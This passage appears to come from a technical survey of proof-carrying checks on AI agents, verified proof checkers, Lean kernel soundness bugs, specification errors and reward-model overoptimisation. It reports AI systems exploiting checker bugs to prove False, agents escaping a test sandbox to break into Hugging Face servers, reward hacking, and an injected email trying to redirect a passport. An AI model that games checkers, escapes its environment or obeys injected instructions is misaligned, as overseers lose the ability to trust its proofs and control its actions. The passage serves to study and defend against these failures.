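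The rule about products looks correct but is unsound. It replaces the comparison $y \cdot a < x \cdot a$ with three simpler conditions: $y \ne x$, $a \ne 0$, and $y < x$ exactly when $a > 0$. This is right for ordinary whole numbers, but a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a signed 8-bit number can be at most 127. If $y = 64$, $x = 0$ and $a = 2$, the product $64 \cdot 2$ comes out as $-128$. The comparison is then true, since $-128 < 0$, but the third condition is false. The rule must also require that the products fit in the available bits. Cai and colleagues noticed the missing condition when they tried and failed to prove the rule sound.

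They found two of the bugs through failed proofs of this kind, six by comparing BCF's code with their own specification, two by random testing, and three by both comparison and testing. Ordinary use would probably not have exposed the unsound rules, because BCF's checker and the verified replacement disagree about invalid proofs, which honest users rarely submit. On 1,588 program files from real projects, the kernel reached the same verdicts with either checker, accepting 1,226 files and rejecting 362.

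### What Keel's theorem assumes

The replacement is Keel. Cai and colleagues first wrote a checker in Lean and proved that each of its 50 rules derives only consequences of the formula being checked, so if a proof ends in a contradiction, the formula cannot be true. They then wrote a 6,616-line C version for the kernel and proved that it accepts a proof only if the Lean version does. The C version also releases all the memory it uses and runs in time proportional to the size of its input.

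The theorem covers every input, including malicious ones, and every permitted response from the kernel, such as refusing to provide memory. Keel may reject a valid proof when memory runs out, which prevents the user from running the program but does not make the kernel less safe.

Cai and colleagues list what the theorem takes for granted:

- The kernel's analyser builds the right formula.
- The definitions of arithmetic on fixed-width numbers are correct.
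- The mathematical model of C matches the real language.
- The kernel functions that Keel calls behave as specified.
- The 268-line program that turns the verified code into C text does so faithfully.
- The C compiler works correctly.

Lean's own checker also belongs on the list, because it could contain bugs. The first assumption matters most to someone running the kernel. If the analyser built the wrong formula, the program could be unsafe even if Keel correctly certified that the formula is never true. Keel depends on the analyser roughly as the shop's classifier depends on the order records.

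Cai and colleagues gathered some evidence for the other assumptions. They proved that their model of C agrees with the one used by CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. They also used a method called fuzzing, running Keel and BCF's checker on the same set of about 64 million altered proofs. Starting from 1,697 existing proofs and six captured from a running kernel, their software changed individual bytes or replaced whole terms, steps and references. It favoured changes that reached new parts of BCF's code, and it recorded crashes, memory errors, memory leaks and runs longer than ten seconds. Whenever BCF accepted a step that Keel rejected, the researchers read the step by hand to determine whether BCF had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification.

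Fuzzing a program that has a correctness proof tests what the proof assumes, such as the compiler. Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of the 64 million inputs. This makes an error in those assumptions less likely but does not rule one out. It provides little evidence about the analyser, which was not used in the test.

Inside the kernel, the verified checker was 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's, although it used slightly more memory. The proof took the most work, and connecting the C code to the Lean version alone took 52,398 lines. AI tools helped to write the proofs, but they did not have to be trusted because Lean checked the result. Keel thus relies on the same division of labour as proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted producer supplies the proof and a trusted checker verifies it.

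### A proof for every action

Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will behave well, so a supplier of AI agents cannot attach such a proof to the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* instead requires the agent to prove, each time it wants to use a tool, that this use complies with a contract. "Contract" here means an agreement between two parties, as in everyday use, but written in formal clauses.

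The agent works inside the Airlock, software that both parties inspect before signing. The Airlock derives the statement the agent must prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The shop's gate, by contrast, applies one fixed test to every request.

The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and 300 euros for the agency's fee. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

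- The bookings commit the family to at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Let $C(s)$ mean that the records $s$ satisfy all three clauses. Each tool comes with a model $D$, where $D(s, s')$ means that the records may change from $s$ to $s'$ while the tool is in use. The agent may see only part of the records, which is its view $v$. Leaving out the time the agent needs to prepare its proof, it must prove that

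$$\forall s:\ \big(\text{View}(s) = v \land C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \big(\exists s'\ D(s, s')\big) \land \big(\forall s'\ (D(s, s') \Rightarrow C(s'))\big)$$

Whatever the hidden part of the records contains, the model must allow at least one outcome for the action, and every outcome it allows must respect the clauses. Without the first requirement, an action the model does not cover would pass automatically, since a statement about all of its outcomes is true when there are none. The full version of this condition also covers changes to the records while the agent prepares its proof.

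In the paper's sample session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement is false and no proof exists. The agent then requests a rating, and the Belvedere gets 5. The Hotel Aurora gets 8 and costs 900 euros for the first night. Nothing has been spent yet, so the agent has to prove that $900 \le 2000$ and $8 \ge 7$, and that the booking does not disclose the passport. If the booking fails, the records still satisfy the clauses. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

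Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an address other than the consulate's. The Airlock cannot detect that the email is suspicious, but it still blocks the passport from being sent because the agent cannot prove that the recipient is on the approved list. Once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

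A simpler gate could protect the budget by limiting each night to 600 euros. But it would reject a night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within the budget. Checking a proof for each action lets the agent divide the money between nights in any way that stays within the budget.

### When the proof depends on a judgement

No formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint what *Proof-Carrying Contracts* calls an "expert", a procedure "whose verdict counts as the truth". In the travel contract, the expert is an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photographs and reviews.

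The proof shows that the Aurora's recorded rating is 8 and that 8 is at least 7. It does not show that the Aurora is a good hotel. If the photographs are ten years old and the building next door is now a construction site, the rating is wrong, but the proof is still valid and the family's money is committed. The clause mentions only the recorded rating, so the theorem that the clauses always hold does not assume that the model is accurate.

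The hotel clause in the travel contract can be proved because it promises less than the family wants. Similarly, the shop's theorem covers accepted refunds, not authorised ones.

The Airlock stores each rating, so a repeated request with the same evidence returns the same answer. This stops the agent from asking until it gets a higher rating, but it also preserves a mistaken rating unless the contract specifies when new evidence permits a new one. The paper suggests that the parties test a proposed expert model on borderline and adversarial cases and specify what evidence it receives. Such tests can estimate how often the model is wrong, but they cannot prove that a particular rating is correct.

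### From compliance to safety

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* distinguishes compliance, which means that the records satisfy the clauses, from safety, which means that the world is as the parties intended.

The compliance theorem has four assumptions. The proof checker must be sound. The models must include every change to the records that can occur while a tool is in use. The contract must start with records that satisfy the clauses, and the Airlock's own routine operations must keep them that way. Finally, the Airlock must run as designed, so that the action it carries out is the one whose proof it checked.

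Safety requires two more. "Fidelity" means that the records $s$ remain a valid description of the world $w$, written $\rho(w, s)$. "Adequacy" means that a world described by compliant records is safe:

$$\rho(w, s) \land C(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(w)$$

The actual charges stay within the 2,000-euro budget if they never exceed the recorded commitments and those commitments never exceed 2,000 euros. The first condition is fidelity, and an unrecorded fee breaks it.

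Fidelity also depends on what a record means. "The hotel confirmed this booking on Monday" stays true if the hotel cancels on Tuesday, but "the family has a room" does not. The parties have to choose which of these the booking record means before anyone can check its accuracy.

The hotel clause is harder. If "safe" means that the expert gave the hotel at least 7, adequacy is trivial and the family learns nothing new from it. If "safe" means that the family will find the hotel acceptable, adequacy requires the model to be right about every hotel it rates 7 or higher, which nobody can prove. The formal goal is also incomplete because it requires a booking for each of the three nights but does not require the hotels to be in the same city. The agent could therefore earn its fee for a trip that no family would want.

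A seventh assumption, isolation, requires that the agent can affect the protected records and services only through the Airlock. Engineers can then establish the models and the fidelity of the records once, without studying the agent, and the results apply to any agent. None of the seven assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, which is an advantage over relying on its training, although the parties now depend on a payment service, a booking service and several hotels.

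### Who answers for each assumption

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* arranges these dependencies in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to the evidence for it. Each condition gets one or more of four labels. Someone has proved it from stated premises, a named party has taken responsibility for it, some measure such as testing or monitoring reduces the risk that it fails, or the parties have accepted that risk. For the travel contract, the assignments might look like this:

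| Condition | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The Airlock records each payment instruction before sending it. | The developer of the payment software, who can prove it |
| The payment service acts only on the Airlock's instructions and respects their limits. | The payment service |
| The booking service's replies respect the requested dates and price. | The booking service |
| The Airlock matches each reply to the right request. | The people who write and operate that software |
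| The hotel keeps the rooms it has confirmed. | The hotel |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The Airlock's provider |
| The clauses and the chosen expert reflect what the parties want. | The family and the agency, who accept the remaining risk |

When something changes, such as the payment service's access rules, the parties can use the list to find which guarantees depended on it and review only those.

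A promise to answer for a failure determines who pays for it, but according to the paper it cannot replace evidence that the condition is true. Under such a promise, the contract might, for instance, compare payment instructions with the service's statements and refund any excess from money set aside. The refund would come after the budget had failed, and the refund software would need its own analysis.

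These arrangements are still a proposal. Lean has checked the theorems, and the code is public, but the paper does not measure whether agents can find the proofs in time or whether people can write contracts that express what they intend. Writing the contracts may be harder, since AI systems are now good at finding proofs, but that skill doesn't help when a contract leaves out a requirement.

The shop could adopt the same scheme. For an ordinary return, the refund agent would prove from the order record that the refund is authorised. The warehouse would be responsible for the accuracy of the returns record, and the bank for the accuracy of the payment record. For a damage claim, the shop would appoint its classifier as the expert, and the agent would prove only that the classifier had accepted the claim. The classifier's supplier could take responsibility only for a measured error rate.

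## Checking the proof checker and the specification

If the refund agent attaches a proof to every ordinary refund, a bug in the proof checker can cost the shop money. So can a misplaced bracket in the formal definition of "authorised". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof of safety covers a deployed system:

1. The verifier is sound, so whatever it accepts really is a proof.
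2. The theory in which the proof is written is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite.
3. The definitions are adequate, so the formal statement means what people mean by "safe".
4. The model matches the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model cannot.

An auditor can start with the checker, the logic and the library of definitions, because thousands of proofs may share them and checking them once benefits all of those proofs. The auditor can then check that the model matches the system, a step that must be repeated for every deployment.

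### The July 2026 bugs in Lean

Lean's kernel is the part of Lean that checks finished proofs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in it within a week.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious one could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition and from which every other statement follows. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July 2026. According to its release notes, such programs already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors.

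On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file relied on a gap in how Lean's kernel checked certain nested data types. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's creator writes that a fix followed one hour later (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*), and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

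Brossard (2026) showed in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, using his own proof that 0 = 1, that the false proof passed at the kernel's strictest setting. His advisory of 2 August wrongly states that no stable release contained the fix, which had been in version 4.32.2 for five days. His advice to recheck existing proofs on a patched kernel still makes sense for anyone who relies on proofs from strangers. An honest author would be very unlikely to trigger the bug, because the exploit took deliberate engineering.

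### What a second checker adds

"The checker is sound" is a claim about every possible input, so no number of correctly handled proofs can establish it. Kang and Kim mention three ways to support it: check the proof again with an independent checker, prove the checker correct, as Cai and colleagues did for Keel, or keep the checker small enough for people to read.

Lean has an independent checker called nanoda. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz proof, but it had an unrelated one, which somebody else had reported and its developers had only just fixed. Kumar produced a single proof file that exploited both bugs and passed both checkers.

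Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one flawed proof in a million:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This is a fair estimate for honest mistakes but not for attacks, because someone who knows a bug in each checker can write one file that exploits both. The second checker still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs two working bugs at once and either team can stop the attack by fixing the bug in its own checker.

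The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), from 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the two July fixes. Five of the twelve fixed soundness bugs and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the bugs could affect people who used comparator without an external checker such as nanoda. The notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), from 14 September, add three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI found these issues, and that one of its agents used one of them to produce two different proofs of `False`. De Moura expects this to continue because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", as Brossard quotes him.

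The fixes show that people and AI systems are now looking hard for such bugs. They don't show how many are left.

How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, tests verification tools by feeding them random inputs. He and colleagues found soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on to approve chip designs for production. Even so, he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. His doubt seems reasonable for the shop's engineer, who proves one theorem about the gate and does not want to be fooled. It is less reassuring when the proofs come from the refund agent, which submits a new one with every refund and may have learned in training that accepted refunds earn reward.

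At least one AI prover has already produced "proofs" of this kind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could make a proof-search command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Anyone who counted those theorems as proved was wrong, although the kernel was not at fault.

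### Reading the list of axioms

Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, which are the statements its proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, shows why this list is worth reading.

While using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review method, the security company found that Lean's logical definition for extracting part of a string disagreed with its compiled code. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof use the result of compiled code, so the researchers could prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. From that contradiction, they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

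The printed list for their theorem has four entries:

| Entry | What the reader has to accept |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal. |
| `Classical.choice` | It is possible to pick an element from any non-empty type. |
| `Quot.sound` | Objects that a definition treats as equivalent become equal. |
| `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` | Lean's compiler and the code it produced gave the right answer. |

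The first three are standard in Lean mathematics. The last adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and a reader who checks for it can reject the "proof" without understanding it. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, but not the kernel or proofs that don't use compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

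Lean's axiom list shows only the trust that Lean records as an axiom. The false Collatz proof listed no axioms because the error was in the kernel. Lean has also failed to record trust in compiled code. In 2023, Carneiro's *soundness bug* gave a proof of `False` that ran compiled code twice to get random answers and relied on the answers differing. The proof worked about one time in four, and Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. Carneiro suggested recording that use of compiled code as an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

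The shop can automate this check by rejecting any refund whose proof depends on anything beyond the three standard axioms. It should also run the proof through comparator and a second checker, and keep all of them up to date.

### Whether the theory is consistent

Even a perfect checker only confirms that a statement follows from the rules of the theory. If the theory were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the claim that an unsafe program is safe.

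Kang and Kim show that for safety statements, consistency is enough to rule this out. Let $\text{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, does something forbidden within $s$ steps. The program is safe if this never happens:

$$\text{Safe}(P) := \forall x\ \forall s\ \neg\text{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

Suppose the theory proves $\text{Safe}(P)$, but the statement is false.

1. Then some input $x_0$ leads to a violation within some number of steps $s_0$.
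2. Running the program for $s_0$ steps is a finite calculation, and the theory can reproduce any finite calculation. It therefore proves $\text{Viol}(P, x_0, s_0)$.
3. The theory now proves both that this violation occurs and that no violation ever occurs, so it is inconsistent.

A consistent theory never proves a false safety statement about the model. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. Kang and Kim still count this as progress, because every proof in the theory depends on the same consistency claim, which logicians have studied for a century, whereas each new program brings an unexamined claim of safety.

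An auditor needs little time to check the logic and should give more to any added axioms, because a single false one can make the theory inconsistent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted 199 findings of unsound axioms in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems.

### How often specifications are wrong

Donaldson points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem's statement or in the definitions it relies on. Two audits from 2026 indicate how common such mistakes are.

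*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person. AI agents wrote their own specifications from the English and tried to prove them equivalent to the official ones. When the two differed, the agent had to argue which was wrong, with a counterexample if possible. This exposed errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The verdicts came from an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Between them, agents based on two other companies' models judged the official specification wrong in nearly all of the same cases.

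The most common errors are easy to make in any formal language. For each error, the table gives the number of specifications that had it and an invented example of the same error in the refund rules. A few specifications had two errors, and the table leaves out the rarer kinds.

| Error | Number | How it might look in the refund rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The rule allows refunds only after 30 days. |
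| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | "The request is in English and the classifier judges it correctly" is false for every Polish request, whatever the classifier does. |
| Missing brackets | 12 | "Every refund is recorded, and every damage refund has a photograph" turns into "every recorded damage refund has a photograph", which allows unrecorded refunds. |
| Missing requirement | 8 | The rule forgets to exclude gift cards. |
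| A demand that some inputs make impossible | 7 | Every order must have a most expensive item, even an order with no items. |
| Misleading whole-number arithmetic | 4 | The rule tests whether $30 - d \ge 0$, where $d$ is the number of days since purchase. |

The last example looks correct but is wrong if the author declares $d$ as a natural number. Lean then calculates $30 - 400$ as 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative, so the test succeeds for every purchase, however old.

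Trying to prove a program correct revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. In 34 cases the Claude agent wrote a program and proved that it met a flawed specification. This happened more often when the error made the specification weaker, since a weak specification is easier to satisfy. Earlier work that Sosso and colleagues cite had used random testing on the specifications and flagged only 18 of the 161 entries.

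Thirteen more entries had sound official specifications, but the agents had read the English differently, and their reading was equally defensible. The shop has the same problem if "within 30 days" could count from either purchase or delivery. If two people formalised the rule separately and then tried to prove their versions equivalent, they would find the difference before a customer did.

A specification for a real payment system would probably get more review than one of CLEVER's exercises, so the 50% error rate doesn't apply directly. But real specifications are much longer, so there are more places where mistakes can occur.

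Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked at more material in less depth. They ran automatic checks on five collections of mathematical problems in Lean, covering 13 released versions and 10,318 entries. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was, for example, unprovable or trivially true. These counts aren't error rates, because many versions contain the same problems, so one mistake may appear several times, and because most of the findings are only warnings about risky patterns such as division without a check for zero. Language models that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed 35% of them as false alarms.

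Language models can also look for errors in meaning that the automatic checks miss. On 92 labelled problems, each assessed for six kinds of error, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about one in four of the errors it reported was real. At that rate, the model can shorten the list of statements a person has to read, but it cannot replace the person.

### A wrong specification worked through

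One of the errors that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe was in an earlier version of a collection called CombiBench. The maintainers have since corrected it. The problem concerns an endless sequence $W$ of the letters a and b that repeats after $N$ letters, where $N$ is the smallest such number and is greater than $2^n$ for a given positive whole number $n$. The task is to prove that at least $n$ different words have a certain property.

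The formal version had to express that $N$ is the smallest period. Its author wrote that no smaller number is a period:

$$\forall N' < N:\ \neg\,\text{Periodic}(W, N')$$

This seems right until $N'$ is 0. A sequence has period $N'$ if moving along by $N'$ letters always leads to the same letter. Moving along by 0 letters does so trivially, so 0 counts as a period of every sequence:

$$W(z + 0) = W(z)$$

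Since $N > 2^n > 0$, the assumption includes the claim that 0 is not a period. That claim is false for every sequence, so no sequence satisfies the assumptions, and any conclusion follows from them. The kernel is right to accept such a proof, but the proof establishes nothing about words made of a and b. Requiring $0 < N' < N$ fixes the statement.

The mathematical theorem now has assumptions that can never all hold, so it is trivially true, just as every component satisfies a contract whose assumptions can never hold. An author can guard against this by giving an example that meets all the assumptions. For the refund rules, the shop could write out a few dozen past cases, including some it should refuse, and have Lean confirm that the formal definition gives the right answer for each. These cases would quickly expose a definition that accepts everything or nothing, though they could not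 prove a definition correct.

A surprisingly easy proof is another warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only because the formal statement was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Rounding in neural network verifiers

The shop might also want a guarantee about its classifier, for instance that slightly brightening a photograph can never turn a rejected damage claim into an accepted one. A neural network verifier tries to prove such statements by calculating limits that the network's output stays within for every input in a given range. Unlike Lean's kernel, it usually works with rounded numbers.

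A common format, single precision, keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216. Suppose part of a network calculates a score from an input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

In exact arithmetic the score equals $x$, so the claim that it always stays below 0.5 is false. But a verifier that calculates the highest score by setting $x = 1$ in single precision gets 0 and certifies the claim. If the shop's server uses a more precise format, it gets a score of 1.

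A verifier can avoid this by rounding every upper limit up. It then replaces 16,777,217 with 16,777,218, obtains an upper limit of 2, and does not certify the claim.

Careful rounding does not solve the opposite problem. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers can certify that $x - \text{score}(x)$ is 0 for every $x$, but a server that runs the network in single precision will still get 1 when $x = 1$. The certified result holds for the mathematical network but not for the deployed one, so Kang and Kim's condition on the match between model and system fails even though the verifier is sound.

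Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this affects existing tools. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the calculations on the machine that runs them, and misled every verifier they tested. Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, trained networks with known but well-hidden violations and used them to find bugs in leading verifiers, which had certified some of these networks as safe.

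An ordinary classifier would rarely contain anything like these constructed examples. If the verifier shows that the score stays far below the threshold, rounding is unlikely to push it over. The shop has more reason to worry if the margin is tiny or the network comes from a supplier it doesn't trust.

### Where verified systems have failed

Studies of verified software have found few errors in the parts that the proofs cover and many more where those parts interact with anything outside them. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the results. They found hundreds of bugs, including some in parts of the CompCert compiler that its correctness proof did not cover. One of these CompCert errors arose because its mathematical model of a processor omitted a limit on the size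 of a number inside an instruction. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code, though every other compiler they tested did.

Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) reached a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three systems that keep several computers in agreement, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. Both studies are old and cover few systems, so their numbers are weak evidence about today's software, but they do suggest where an auditor should look. In the shop, that would be the code that reads the order records and passes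 payments to the bank.

An adversary can exploit a mismatch between the specification and the real system. In July 2026, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment through its package registry and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim explain that the tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. OpenAI had no proof that the environment was secure, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

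### A bet on expert review

If checkers and specifications can both be wrong, the last safeguard is people who look at the proof. In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on how well that safeguard works, payable to the winner's chosen charity. One has worked on formal methods and computer security for about eight years, and the other writes and reviews the programs that extend Lean.

The bet is on whether someone will publish, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and is found to be flawed only after 48 hours or more. The flaw may be in the specification or come from a bug in Lean.

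The security specialist expects this to happen. AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can score the results automatically. Such training regularly produces models that cheat, and a model that learns to get past both the checker and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too. It is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its reported Lean bugs by looking for them, or found some because a model was cheating in training.

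The Lean specialist agrees that more bugs will appear and that models will exploit them, but expects experts to notice in time. Comparator works with a plain data file containing the finished proof, which reviewers can inspect without running any of the author's code. Lean also gives reviewers many ways to examine a proof, and a trick that gets past one tends to fail in another. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code.

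That case partly supports both sides. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and the bug report. But according to the security specialist, anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating, even before they knew exactly how.

The Lean specialist admits to having thought less about wrong specifications than about bugs in Lean, though wrong specifications may be the more likely way to lose the bet. A programmer can search for the traces a kernel bug leaves, but the flawed specifications in CLEVER were accepted as the official answers until someone tried to prove them equivalent to another version.

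## Measuring the errors of reward models and classifiers

Cai and colleagues could prove their proof checker sound because logic defines which proofs are valid. Nobody can state a matching theorem about the refund classifier, because no formula defines which damage claims the shop's panel of senior staff would approve. A neural network verifier can prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when a photograph is made slightly brighter, but not that the answer is right.

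The shop therefore has to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, by comparing its answers with the panel's on a sample of requests. It needs two rates, where the vertical bar means "given that the request is":

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{unauthorised})$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{authorised})$$

A single accuracy figure combines false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests are unauthorised, and the classifier accepts 150 of those and rejects 50 authorised ones. It classifies 98% of all requests correctly, but its false acceptance rate is 50%.

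### How the rates vary with the input

Most published error measurements concern the checkers used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these checkers and their mistakes.

| Checker | Material | False acceptances | False rejections |
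|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for comparing answers | Competition maths | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | The same maths problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model for maths | Answers, with artificially made wrong ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak language-model judge | Medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language-model judge | Science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The rows come from several studies with different standards of truth, so they can't be used to rank the checkers, but they show that the direction of the errors varies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

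A single checker's error rates also vary with what it is checking. One verifier rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as stronger models supplied the answers, presumably because their mistakes are more convincing. A rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, so a test set whose right answers were all below 10,000 would not have exposed the error.

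Some judges respond to wording unrelated to correctness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All three models are now old, but the result shows how much a judge's error rate can rise when someone looks for its weak points.

### When a model optimises the score

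An error rate measured on ordinary requests applies to requests that weren't selected for their classifier scores. But if the shop rewards its agent for every accepted refund, training will favour whatever the classifier overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple version of this effect. Let an output's score be its true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Among outputs with score $s$, the average true quality is

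$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Average quality still rises with the score in this model, so errors unrelated to quality can explain why high-scoring outputs are worse than their scores, but not why quality would fall as scores rise.

Gao and colleagues' experiments did produce a decline. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest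 proxy score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score $R$ followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

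The same pattern has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions against a list of grading criteria reached its best gold score, 31.2%, near step 240. By step 600 its gold score had fallen, although its proxy score had climbed to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon during training. On 320 held-out questions, 141 of its answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

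More preference data delays the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term sets the limit, so letting a model move further than the data supports gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. In experiments that selected among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% when $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000.

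A rise in one kind of failure is a warning sign even when the overall score improves. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this pattern in some runs with robots trained using visual reward models, where task success rose at the same time. Some scoring errors, however, do not cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so choosing the top-scoring output does no harm.

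### An experiment with an exact oracle

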